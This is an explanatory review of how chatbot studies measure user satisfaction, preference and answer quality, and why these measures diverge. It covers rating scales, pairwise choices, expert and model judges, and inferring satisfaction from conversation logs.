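# User Satisfaction and Answer Quality in Chatbot Studies: How Each Is Measured and Why They Diverge

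## What satisfaction, preference and answer quality mean

A chatbot is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in written conversation. Most current chatbots run on large language models, systems that learn to produce text by training on very large collections of it. Developers and researchers assess a chatbot's answers in two broad ways. They can ask users whether the answers served them, or they can compare the answers with something other than the user's opinion, such as a list of correct answers, a specialist's verdict or the outcome of the user's task. The two assessments often agree, but users also rate wrong answers highly and sometimes dislike answers that evaluators consider better. A company that improves its chatbot by one measure may therefore be making it worse by the other.

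Some of the disagreement in the literature is only about how terms are used. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and indicate which they prefer. The title refers to satisfaction, but the data record preferences, and a user can prefer one of two answers without being satisfied with either.

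### Five terms

Satisfaction is a user's own report of how well an answer or a conversation served them. Preference is a person's choice among two or more answers, even if none of them satisfies that person. Perceived quality is how accurate, helpful or clear a reader thinks an answer is. Measured quality is the score an answer gets when someone or something other than the user evaluates it using an answer key, a rubric (a written list of what a good answer should contain) or a task result. Correctness is the part of measured quality that concerns whether the answer is true or works.

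Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how long she has to appeal a parking fine. It replies that she has 28 days from the date on the notice, which is the rule where she lives. She believes the answer and gives it four stars out of five. Any of the five quantities could have been different without the others changing. If the 28 days had run out the week before, she might have given the reply two stars while believing it just as firmly. She prefers the same reply when the alternative is vaguer, but not when the alternative includes a draft of the appeal letter. If a colleague told her that chatbots often get legal deadlines wrong, she would doubt the 28 days but still be glad that the reply told her where on the notice to look. If a grader added a line to the rubric for naming the appeal form, the score would drop even though the answer was still true. If the council had cut the period to 21 days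 last month, the reply would be false, but she would still have given it four stars, and a grader working with last year's key would have given it the same mark.

### A wrong answer the user cannot check

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US federal court sanctioned attorneys for submitting court cases that an AI system had invented. The attorneys could have looked the cases up. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies, cites the case and points out that in everyday use even a genuine source can be hard for a reader to identify or inspect. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) argues that chatbots now also give people derivations and audits they could not have worked out alone, and that reading one is not enough to decide whether to believe it. Asking for an explanation may not help either, because the model can add detail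 without giving any more support for the doubtful claim.

Users are left to judge what they can see in the answer. In the qualitative study *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators were satisfied with some answers that gave no concrete steps for solving the problem. One evaluator gave lower ratings when a chatbot mentioned that it had confirmed some schedules but gave no reference. The missing reference lowered the answer's perceived quality but did not show that the schedules were wrong. Evaluators also tended to look at sources only superficially.

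Economists say that purchases of this kind have credence qualities. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated search goods, such as clothes, which a buyer can inspect beforehand, from experience goods, such as wine, which a buyer can judge after consuming them. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, "which are expensive to judge even after purchase". Car repair is the standard example. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes a car that needs only a motor adjustment. If the mechanic replaces the whole engine, the car runs and the owner perceives no difference. The owner can observe whether the problem is gone but not whether the repair was the right one.

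According to Chiu and Karni's (2020) restatement in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, the trouble arises when the seller knows more than the customer about what the customer needs and it is cheaper for the same seller to diagnose the problem and do the repair. Darby and Karni argued that sellers in such a market will persistently prescribe more than necessary, and that competition does not stop them. Better-informed buyers seem to receive different treatment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a physician or a physician's relative to undergo one of seven major operations.

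The comparison partly holds for chatbots, since a chatbot also both interprets what the question requires and supplies it. How far an answer is a credence good, though, depends on the request. A user can check the tone of a rewritten email before sending it and test a spreadsheet formula by running it, but someone who asks which tax rule applies may never learn that the reply was wrong. A chatbot can also give a wrong answer without a motive, whereas a mechanic's fraud requires one. The car owner at least discovers whether the car starts, but someone who asks what caused a medieval famine gets no such signal, so a rating given a minute later cannot reflect one.

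### A correct refusal

If someone asks for instructions that could hurt people, and the developer's rubric requires the chatbot to decline, a refusal gets full marks even though the user doesn't get what they asked for. Correctness hardly applies, because a refusal asserts almost nothing that could be true or false. Its measured quality depends almost entirely on the rubric, which reflects someone's policy about what a chatbot should do.

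*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports an experiment in which 480 participants evaluated 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Direct refusals drew the most negative reactions. Partial compliance, in which the model gives general information but leaves out the actionable details, was the best-received refusal strategy and cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with direct refusal. Ratings of satisfaction, helpfulness, transparency and willingness to use the system again clustered tightly, so concepts with distinct definitions can be hard to distinguish in questionnaire data.

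The same experiment asked participants whether each response was ethically appropriate. The kind of response accounted for about 22% of the variation in their judgements, and whether the person asking meant harm accounted for about 0.04%. Their judgements depended much more on what the model did than on the intent behind the request, so their approval or annoyance is weak evidence of whether a given refusal was right.

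### A correct answer the user cannot apply

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios. Participants had to list conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which newer language models have since surpassed. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

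When given the complete scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants, they named one in roughly 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. The participants' final answers included one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants who used the models.

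Some of the loss came from what participants told the models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. More was lost when participants used the models' replies. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than copying the model's suggestions at random. Many participants saw a correct answer but could not tell it from the wrong ones, so this case overlaps with that of answers nobody can check. These figures don't measure whether participants were pleased with the conversations.

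### Who measures quality

In the medical experiment, the same models appear very good at naming relevant conditions when judged by their replies to a full scenario, but poor when judged by the conditions that people listed with their help. Any report of "measured quality" therefore needs to state who or what did the measuring.

Experts can recognise errors that a layperson would miss, and they can give credit for a good answer that nobody foresaw. However, they usually see only the text, not the person who has to act on it. An answer key fixes expert judgement in advance. In Bean and colleagues' study, three doctors revised the scenarios until they all agreed on the right course of action, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Scoring against a key is quick and consistent, but a key covers only the questions its makers thought of, in the form they posed them. Bean and colleagues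 also tested the models on medical exam questions matched to the scenarios. The exam scores were higher than the results with participants in 26 of 30 comparisons and largely uncorrelated with them, so even if the exam key was sound, the scores did not predict how the models would perform with users.

A task result, such as whether a patient chose the right level of care or whether a program runs, is the measure closest to what the user wanted. But it also depends on much besides the answer, such as the user's skill or a symptom the user forgot to mention.

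An outside rater is a person who judges an answer to someone else's prompt and must guess the purpose behind it from the prompt and the answer. The score counts as measured quality because it does not come from the user, but it records the rater's own perceived quality, and a rater who doesn't know the subject can be as mistaken as the user. A model judge is a language model that scores or compares answers. It works from similar material at much lower cost, and its scores can differ from users' ratings in a consistent direction. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that model judges rated refusals on safety or ethical grounds significantly more favourably than users did. There was no such gap for refusals on technical grounds, such as a lack of real-time data. Pasch calls the gap a "moderation bias", which implies that users' ratings are the standard. A developer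 whose policy calls for those refusals could equally say that the users were biased, and the comparison alone cannot show which view is right.

### Two senses of divergence

Satisfaction and quality diverge at the answer level when users rate a single assistant's wrong answers as highly as its right ones. They diverge at the assistant level when users are more satisfied with the assistant whose answers are worse overall. Either can occur without the other, as an invented example shows. Two assistants each answer 100 questions, and users rate every answer from 1 to 5.

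| | Right answers | Mean rating when right | Mean rating when wrong | Mean rating overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 70 | 4.35 | 3.85 | 4.2 |
| Assistant B | 82 | 3.89 | 3.39 | 3.8 |

The overall mean for A is 0.70 × 4.35 + 0.30 × 3.85 = 4.2, and for B it is 0.82 × 3.89 + 0.18 × 3.39 = 3.8. Users do reward correctness, since they score right answers half a point higher than wrong ones within each assistant. A still has the higher mean despite being less accurate, because its answers score 0.46 points more than equally correct answers from B, perhaps for a warmer tone or a clearer layout. B's twelve additional right answers add only 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06 points to its average. B could not catch up through accuracy alone, because it would average only 3.89 with all 100 answers right. Even if all of A's answers were wrong, its average would be 3.85, which is still above B's present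 score.

A researcher who pooled all 200 answers would report that users prefer correct answers, because they rate them higher (4.10 against 3.68), while one who ranked the assistants would report that users prefer the less accurate assistant. Both would be right, and neither result can be inferred from the other. Divergence also has different explanations at the two levels. Answer-level divergence suggests that users cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones, or do not care whether an answer is correct. Assistant-level divergence can arise simply because users care more about something other than correctness.

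Usability researchers were comparing satisfaction with performance well before chatbots, in studies of menus, search tools and pointing devices. The international standard ISO 9241-11 divides usability into effectiveness (for example, how few errors people make), efficiency (for example, how quickly they finish) and satisfaction. In 2000, Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk found no correlation among the three and recommended measuring each separately. *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (Hornbæk and Law, 2007) then analyzed raw data from 73 studies. In the 39 that measured both effectiveness and satisfaction, the average correlation was .164, with a 95% confidence interval of ± .062. At that average, one measure accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the other. Still, the correlation was positive in 86% of the studies.

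Users' preferences seem to match their performance more closely when studies compare whole interfaces. Hornbæk and Law describe an earlier analysis in which Nielsen and Levy looked only at whether, across 57 studies, people preferred the interface with the better performance. People did in about three-quarters of cases. In the other quarter, a designer who followed preference would have picked the interface on which people did worse.

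Other work has challenged the low correlations. *Usability and User Experience Design and Evaluation* (2021) reports that a replication with a large set of industrial studies found strong correlations, and *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009) found evidence of a single underlying construct of usability with objective and subjective factors. When participants rated their satisfaction may explain some of the difference. Hornbæk and Law discussed another data set with correlations of about .5 and noted that its participants had rated their satisfaction after each task, while most studies in their own sample asked only once or twice per participant.

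Six of the 73 studies asked people directly how accurate they had been, but even these answers correlated with actual accuracy at only .22 on average, which Hornbæk and Law could not distinguish from zero. Many of the tasks were simple, such as pointing and clicking, where people usually know when they have missed the target. A wrong date in a fluent paragraph is harder to notice, so the correlation may well be weaker for chatbots, although none of these studies tested one.

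## How studies ask people about satisfaction

Most studies of satisfaction with chatbots rely on asking users to choose a number on a short scale. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses one of the more carefully worded versions. Its 115 participants, all native Chinese speakers, planned trips, meals, gifts and courses of study with an assistant. After each conversation, they reviewed it and rated every answer from 1 to 5. A 1 meant very dissatisfied and not helpful, a 3 meant the answer gave some inspiration but too little detail, a 4 meant it helped but could still improve, and a 5 meant no better answer was obvious.

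With labels like these, someone who found an answer useful but could imagine a better one should choose 4, but might easily choose 5 if only the ends of the scale were labeled. A single item takes seconds to answer, so researchers can repeat it for every chatbot answer, but they can't tell from the score why someone chose it. For scores of 3 or below, Wang, Guo and colleagues therefore also asked for the main reason: too little detail, too little variety, a missed requirement, a plan that would not work in practice, or something else.

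### Other single questions

Some studies use a slider from 0 to 100 instead of a 5-point scale. They might ask "How satisfied are you with this answer?", with "not at all" at one end and "completely" at the other. PRISM, a large international collection of chatbot conversations, used a slider of this kind. Ties are rarer on a slider because someone who would give two answers 4 out of 5 can put one at 74 and the other at 81. That seven-point difference may mean little, though, if the same person would reverse the scores the next day. One person may also choose 70 where another who is equally satisfied chooses 85, so sliders are better for comparing answers rated by the same person than for comparing people.

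Thumbs up or down ("Was this answer helpful?") reduces a rating scale to two options, and the result depends on where each user draws the line between them. Wang, Guo and colleagues counted ratings of 4 or higher as satisfying, which covered 6,799 of their 8,060 answers (84%). A stricter user might give a thumbs up only to answers they would rate 5. Users of a public chatbot can also ignore the buttons, so a thumbs-up rate of 80% describes only the people who felt strongly enough to vote.

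A forced choice ("Which answer do you prefer?") measures the direction of a preference but not its strength. People who see no difference must still pick, so some of the choices are random.

Some studies ask whether the chatbot met the person's expectations. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) asked after each task whether the model fell short of, met or exceeded expectations. The answers are useful for finding disappointment but unreliable for ranking chatbots, because a weak chatbot can exceed low expectations while a strong one only meets high ones.

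Asking about intention to use again ("I would use this chatbot again for a task like this") comes closer to measuring behaviour than the other questions do. The answer is still a prediction, and people return to tools they dislike when an employer pays for them or they know of no alternative. In the earlier experiment on refusals, willingness to use the system again closely tracked satisfaction, so this question may add little unless researchers can also check who came back.

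### Questionnaires and Cronbach's alpha

Asking several questions on one theme makes a questionnaire less sensitive to a misread or oddly worded question. Chatbot studies often borrow scales from older research. The Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), from 2003, includes a four-item scale of usefulness called performance expectancy. Morabito and colleagues gave participants a version of this scale after they had used a chatbot. Participants rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with statements including "I found this chatbot useful" and "Using this chatbot increased my productivity". On the Godspeed scale of perceived intelligence, which comes from research on robots, people rate a system from 1 to 7 between five pairs of opposites: incompetent to competent, ignorant to knowledgeable, irresponsible to responsible, unintelligent to intelligent, and foolish to sensible.

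None of these items mentions satisfaction. The Godspeed pairs measure a form of perceived quality of the system as a whole, not of a particular answer. The UTAUT items are closer to satisfaction, but someone can agree that a chatbot made them faster and still have disliked using it. The statement about productivity also records the user's impression, which may differ from their measured speed.

Averaging different kinds of items can make a score even harder to interpret. Morabito and colleagues averaged the four usefulness items with four on ease of use and one on whether participants had used the chatbot as much as possible. A higher average could mean that participants found the chatbot more useful, found it easier to use, or used it more.

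Researchers usually check whether items belong together with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − Σsᵢ² / s²ₜ)

Here k is the number of items, sᵢ² is the variance of people's answers to item i, and s²ₜ is the variance of their total scores. If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If people who score high on one item also score high on the rest, the totals vary more and alpha approaches 1. For example, if four items each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.6, the variance of the totals is 4 + 12 × 0.6 = 11.2, and alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4/11.2) = 0.86. Many researchers treat an alpha of 0.7 as the minimum.

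Alpha can be high simply because a questionnaire has many items. Eight items with the same correlation of 0.6 would reach 0.92. Alpha can also be high when a questionnaire measures two unrelated things. If four items on usefulness correlate at 0.8 with one another, four on ease of use do the same, and the two groups do not correlate at all, alpha for the eight items together is still 0.81. A high alpha also doesn't show that the common theme is satisfaction, since five rewordings of "this chatbot seems clever" would easily produce one. Alpha is undefined for a single item, because the formula divides by k − 1, which is then zero. Researchers who want to know how stable a single rating is have to ask the same people again.

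### A mean of 4.2 out of 5

A mean rating of 4.2 would be about average in one study and the lowest score in another. Participants in the study by Wang, Guo and colleagues gave an average of 4.23. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,206 sessions in which paid crowd workers talked with one of six models, usually for 10 to 15 minutes, and then answered questions from an automated interviewer. The interviewer asked for a rating from 1 to 5, and every model averaged between 4.38 and 4.71.

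The same people were less positive in their comments than in their ratings. Liu and colleagues used a language model to convert the comments to a scale of 1 (bad), 2 (mediocre) and 3 (good), and general opinions of the assistants averaged 1.97. The assistants also ranked differently on the two measures. The Llama model had the highest rating, at 4.71, but the second-lowest score for general comments, at 1.80. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rating, at 4.38, but the second-highest score for general comments, at 2.06. Some of the negativity in the comments may come from sorting errors. The software that sorted the comments by theme was right about only 71% of those it labelled general opinions, and if some of the others were suggestions for improvement, they would sound critical whatever the person thought overall.

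Weaker models can also get high average ratings. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), annotators rated answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early model, on a scale from 1 to 7, and about 80% of the answers scored above the midpoint.

A mean also hides how the ratings are spread. A chatbot has a mean rating of 4.2 if 80% of users give it a 5 and 20% give it a 1. It has the same mean if 80% give it a 4 and 20% give it a 5, although no one is dissatisfied in that case.

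Part of every score comes from the person who gives it. Wang, Guo and colleagues tried several ways of predicting their participants' ratings. Copying the score that the same person had given to the most similar answer in a different kind of task produced predictions that correlated with the real ratings at 0.33. Language models that judged the answer without any information about the person reached at most 0.21. If different people rate two assistants, a gap between the mean scores may therefore come from the people. A score of 4.2 is informative when it can be compared with the score of another assistant, or an earlier version of the same one, on the same question with similar users and tasks.

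### Remembered use and particular answers

Ratings also depend on what people have in front of them when they answer. In *Understanding User Experience in Large Language Model Interactions*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) used an online survey to ask people to sum up from memory how satisfied they were with language models for each of seven kinds of use. They received 411 responses, 297 in Chinese and 114 in English. More than 80% of those who used the models for work on texts, such as summaries and translations, were satisfied. Dissatisfaction was highest for requests for creative ideas, at about 9% of the Chinese-language respondents who made them and 18% of the English-language ones.

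A survey like this can show which uses people are satisfied with, but it cannot link their satisfaction to particular answers. Someone who has asked for fifty translations gives one rating for all of them, and nobody knows whether the best, the worst or the latest counted most. The sample was also unusual, because the survey spread mainly through the social media of graduate students and professors, and people interested in language models were more likely to fill it in.

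In *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses* (2024), Kim, Lee and colleagues asked about particular answers. Participants looked through their own ChatGPT conversations from the previous 30 days and marked the answers that had dissatisfied them. For each answer, they chose one or more causes from a list of seven and rated how dissatisfied each cause had made them, from 1 to 10. The 107 participants submitted 307 conversations containing 511 such answers. After removing unsuitable entries, including conversations that participants remembered poorly, the researchers analysed 377 answers from 94 people. All came from GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old.

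| Cause of dissatisfaction | Share of causes reported | Mean severity (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Misread the user's intent | 32.2% | 5.56 |
| Too general or unoriginal | 20.5% | 5.09 |
| Disappointing format or tone | 20.3% | 6.14 |
| Inaccurate or inconsistent | 15.9% | 6.52 |
| Reasoning hard to understand | 5.2% | 4.81 |
| Refused to answer | 5.2% | 6.37 |
| Unethical, harmful or biased | 0.8% | 6.25 |

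Misread intent was the most frequent cause of dissatisfaction and inaccuracy the most severe, though inaccuracy's severity score was significantly higher only than that of lack of depth. The percentages for each cause do not show how often ChatGPT disappointed people, since participants submitted only conversations with at least one bad answer and earned an extra £0.75 for each further one they reported from a conversation. Inaccuracy may be more common than its 15.9% share suggests, because participants could not report errors they had not noticed. However, participants who looked back on past conversations may have discovered problems they would have missed if they had rated the answers immediately, such as code that did not run.

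More recent studies ask people sooner after they chat. Liu and colleagues interviewed people right after they had finished chatting, and Wang, Guo and colleagues had people rate every answer at the end of each conversation. Researchers can use these ratings to identify the answer that spoiled a conversation, but people give them after seeing how the conversation ended, which may affect their ratings. Interrupting people after each answer would avoid that problem but might change what they typed next.

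Developers would not need to ask users about satisfaction if they could detect dissatisfaction from users' next messages. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 824 English messages from the data that Kim and colleagues had collected. About 17.8% of the messages followed an answer that the user had marked as dissatisfying. One user, for example, asked for an Instagram profile text for a watch shop and replied to the result with "SHORTER". Saito and colleagues scored several detection methods by average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged messages that follow a dissatisfying answer, averaged over stricter and looser settings. Flagging at random would score 17.8%, and the best methods scored about 33%. Users' messages therefore contain some signs of dissatisfaction, but far too few to replace asking them.

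### Rating answers singly or choosing between them

Whether a study asks for ratings or preferences can change which assistant wins, even if people's opinions stay the same. Suppose five people ask for a weekend plan. Assistant A's plan is excellent but requires a car, while assistant B's is good and uses trains. The three who can drive would probably prefer A, so A would win by majority. But the other two might rate A so low that B has the higher average rating.

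| | Rating of A | Rating of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (drives) | 5 | 4 | A |
| Ben (drives) | 5 | 4 | A |
| Chloe (drives) | 5 | 4 | A |
| Dev (does not drive) | 1 | 4 | B |
| Eva (does not drive) | 1 | 4 | B |
| Result | mean 3.4 | mean 4.0 | A wins 3 to 2 |

B has the higher mean rating, but more people choose A. Counting choices gives Ana's mild preference the same weight as Dev's strong one, while the mean also reflects how far apart each person's ratings are. The mean is therefore more informative, provided the gap between 1 and 4 means about the same to Dev as to everyone else.

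Human annotators' ratings and comparisons also often disagree. Bansal and colleagues had annotators rate single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, say which of two answers was better or whether they were equal. They then checked whether annotators had chosen the higher-rated answer in each of 500 pairs. The ratings and choices agreed for only 40.6% of the pairs. When GPT-3.5 did both tasks for 42,000 pairs, its ratings and choices agreed for 42%.

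In most of the mismatches, one method gave a tie and the other a winner. This happened in 45.0% of the human pairs, while the two methods picked opposite winners in 14.2%. Some disagreement would have appeared even with the same method. When Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices with the majority of three others, giving half credit if only one side said "equal", agreement was 62.7%. Giving the same half credit when comparing ratings with choices yields 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%. By this rough check, switching between ratings and choices caused no more disagreement than switching annotators.

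Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the method affects which system looks better. They built two systems on the same base model, one tuned with ratings and the other with choices (both supplied by GPT-3.5), and had people judge each against a reference model on 553 instructions. When the judges compared answers directly, the system tuned with choices beat the reference model 45.1% of the time and the one tuned with ratings 39.2%. When they rated answers one at a time, the system tuned with ratings led by only 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The evidence that the winner changed is therefore weak, but the evidence that the 5.9-point lead disappeared is stronger.

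Psychologists have found firmer evidence of reversals outside AI, and have an explanation for them. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Those who saw only the smaller one offered about $24, while those who saw only the larger one offered about $20. That difference was not statistically significant on its own, but the overall reversal was.

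Hsee argues that some features are hard to judge in isolation. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so a student who sees only one dictionary goes by the condition of its cover, which is easy to judge. A student who sees both can compare the number of entries, and gives that more weight than a torn cover.

The result also holds for salaries. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) describe an experiment in which people set salaries for two programmers, one with more experience of the required language and the other with better grades. People who saw both offered the experienced one more, $33,200 against $31,200. People who saw only one offered $26,800 if it was the experienced programmer and $32,700 if it was the one with better grades. Everyone answered by naming a salary, so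 the reversal must come from whether people saw one candidate or both. Bansal and colleagues changed both the number of answers people saw and the kind of response they gave, so their data cannot separate the two effects.

The reasoning behind these experiments also applies to chatbots, although the experiments didn't test any. People can tell whether a single answer is clear and polite, but an answer about tax that leaves out an exemption looks complete until they see another answer that mentions it. Single ratings should therefore favour clear, polite answers, while side-by-side choices should favour more complete ones. Hsee and colleagues also argue that a feature becomes easier to judge alone once people know its range. For example, a test score is easier to judge when people know the best and worst possible results. Researchers who collect single ratings could get some of the benefit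 of comparison by first showing people one poor answer and one excellent one.

Choosing between two answers is not necessarily more reliable than scoring one. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that assertive, wordy or sycophantic answers swayed model judges more when they compared two answers than when they scored one, even though they were told to assess only whether the answer followed the request. The judges also resisted calling a tie when the two answers were matched for quality. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, points out that the reversals between the two methods do not settle whether either can be trusted. For chatbots, which method is better depends partly on the purpose. People normally see one answer at a time, so single ratings are closer to their experience, while a comparison can reveal what they would have wanted had they known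 it was possible. The order of the answers can also affect the result of a comparison.

*Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?* (Popp, Keck and colleagues) compared six methods on the same texts. Four produced numbers: ratings on a 5-point scale, yes-or-no judgements, choices between two texts, and picking the best and worst of four. The other two were interviews and written comments. Twenty people, five for each numerical method, judged eight answers from four models to a question about an intranet page. GPT-4 came first overall and Mistral-7B last under all four numerical methods. Llama-2-70B came second under three of them, but Luminous Base, which had by far the lowest benchmark score of the four models, came second when people chose between two texts. With five people per method, this difference could be due to who was in each group.

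Rating eight texts took 26 minutes on average, while comparing them in pairs took 61, because eight texts make 28 pairs. Popp and colleagues estimated that a properly sized comparison of the four models would cost about €169 with ratings and €3,673 with pairwise choices. Three of the five people who made pairwise choices found the task tedious or exhausting, and some skimmed the texts. Two of the five who gave yes-or-no judgements wanted an option such as "partly true".

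## Who gives the rating: the user, another person or a model

Someone who took no part in the conversation can also answer all of these questions. This is often more practical, since outside raters are easier to recruit than a chatbot's actual users. But the person who wrote the prompt and an outside rater know different things, and their ratings can differ for that reason alone.

### What the author of a prompt knows

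Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to "write a short message to my landlord about the broken heating" and gets a friendly, well-written note. An outside rater might give it 5 out of 5, while the tenant gives it 2. The landlord has already ignored two friendly notes, and the tenant now wants something firm that he can show to the council. None of this is in the prompt, so the rater doesn't know it. The outside judges in one of the studies of rewritten prompts also lacked this kind of background. Showing the rater the whole conversation would help only if the earlier notes came up in it.

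The nearest direct test concerns emotions rather than satisfaction. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions that writers assigned to their own posts with the labels that six other people and five language models gave each post. Agreement with the writers ranged from 0 to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Raters from the writer's own group did only slightly better than the others, with an F1 of 0.32 against 0.28. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when raters miss labels or add wrong ones. The models did better than the human raters on most emotions. The study did not test chatbot answers, but outsiders may do even worse with them, because people often write posts to convey a feeling and rarely write prompts to explain what would satisfy them.

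Users also have their own standards. Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025), in *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, analysed conversations in which people seeking emotional support rated their supporter's messages from 1 to 5 during the conversation. In 81.4% of the conversations, more than 60% of the ratings were 4 or 5. In this group, 94% of messages offering sympathy or reassurance got a 4 or 5, as did 91% of those offering questions, suggestions or information. In the remaining conversations, the figures were 44% and 33%. The second group's figures are lower partly because Fu and colleagues sorted people by their ratings, so the gap between the two kinds of message is more informative. It was 3 percentage points in the first group and 11 in the second. A rater who had learned from the first group that people rate advice about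 as highly as sympathy would misjudge the second group.

### What an expert may know instead

A housing adviser who reads the tenant's note might object that it leaves out the date the heating failed, which the tenant may have to prove later. She knows to look for the date because she has seen how similar disputes ended.

Experts judge some qualities more reliably than others. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinically trained raters scored emotional-support replies on three qualities (Soothe, Reframe and Endorse). Their agreement (kappa) was .80 for Soothe and .69 for Reframe, but only .40 for Endorse, with a 95% confidence interval from .04 to .64. One expert's opinion that a reply endorses too much is therefore not enough to discount users' ratings of it.

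The tenant also knows things the adviser doesn't. She might give a low rating to a mild message that he chose because he hopes to renew the lease. So when an expert and an author disagree, either the expert has seen a flaw or she has misread the purpose. Researchers could find out which by showing the author the expert's objection and asking the author to rate the message again.

### Inferring satisfaction from conversation logs

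Most users of a public chatbot never rate anything, so some companies have a language model estimate satisfaction from what users type. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, describe one such method, SPUR, which they tested on Microsoft's Bing Copilot. It starts from a few hundred conversations that users rated thumbs up or down. GPT-4 reads each conversation with its rating and lists up to three ways the user showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. It then condenses these lists into a rubric of ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction. The lists are too long to process at once, so GPT-4 works in batches and revises the rubric after each one.

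To score a new conversation, GPT-4 decides whether each of the twenty signs is present. A sign that is absent scores 0, and one that is present scores from 1 to 10 for how strongly it is likely to affect the user's satisfaction. The total is

R = Σsᵢ − Σdⱼ

where the sᵢ are the scores for satisfaction and the dⱼ those for dissatisfaction, so R runs from −100 to 100. If a user thanks the chatbot (7), asks a curious follow-up question (4) and corrects a mistake (5), R is 7 + 4 − 5 = 6.

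SPUR originally labeled conversations only as satisfied or dissatisfied. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) added a neutral label for scores between −k and k. The user in the example would be labeled satisfied if k is 5 but neutral if k is 10. SPUR scores whole conversations, but a developer can apply the same idea to one answer by having the model read as far as the user's next message and label the answer before it.

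On Bing Copilot, the reference labels came only from users who clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. SPUR learned from about 400 conversations and reached an F1 of 75.4 out of 100. GPT-4 without the rubric reached 68.3, and a simple linear model trained on the same conversations reached 73.3, so the rubric's main advantage over the linear model was that people could read it. Lin and colleagues also tried a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer, and it scored 52.7. Microsoft points out that such models usually learn from people other than the user in the conversation. That may explain the low score, but this reward model was also far smaller than GPT-4.

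Lin and colleagues also tested SPUR on three sets of older, task-oriented conversations. Another research team had added the satisfaction labels, so the results measure agreement with people outside the conversations. The tests showed that rubrics do not transfer well between kinds of conversation. Replacing the Copilot rubric with one learned from the same kind of conversation as those being rated raised F1 by an average of 13%.

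### Thanks, silence and follow-up questions

Each sign in such a rubric can also mean something else. *RUBICON Rubric Based Evaluation of Domain Specific Human AI Conversations* (2024) includes a sample rubric for a debugging assistant that treats gratitude as a sign that the bug is fixed. But a programmer who types "thanks, I'll try that" has not run the code yet, and one who types "ok, thanks anyway" has given up.

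An answer is even harder to label when the user doesn't reply. A user who copies a working formula and closes the window leaves the same log as one who gives up and phones a colleague. The last answer in every conversation has no next message, so a model's label for it can depend only on the answer itself and the mood of earlier messages.

Lin and colleagues suggest that follow-up questions can show that an answer aroused the user's curiosity, while repeated rephrasing can show dissatisfaction. But a user who asks "How do I do that in Excel?" may be pleased and ready for the next step, or may have just received instructions for the wrong program. The model can distinguish these cases only if the user had mentioned Excel before.

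Single words can mislead in the same way. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that users often wrote words such as "no" and "don't" after disappointing replies, but a satisfied user could also write, "No, don't change anything, it's perfect."

Copilot users also gave less praise and more complaint in their messages than through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Lin and colleagues found this by running two detectors on Copilot for a week, one for gratitude and one for negative feedback. A company that counted only the thumbs ratings would therefore think its users were happier than their messages suggest.

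Later research treats the inferred scores as satisfaction. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) uses SPUR to study how a match between the user's and the chatbot's expertise affects users' experience. Microsoft used SPUR to report that people are more satisfied when they complete more complex tasks. They may be more satisfied, or they may just be more likely to type "thank you" after finishing something difficult.

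### Predicting a particular user's ratings

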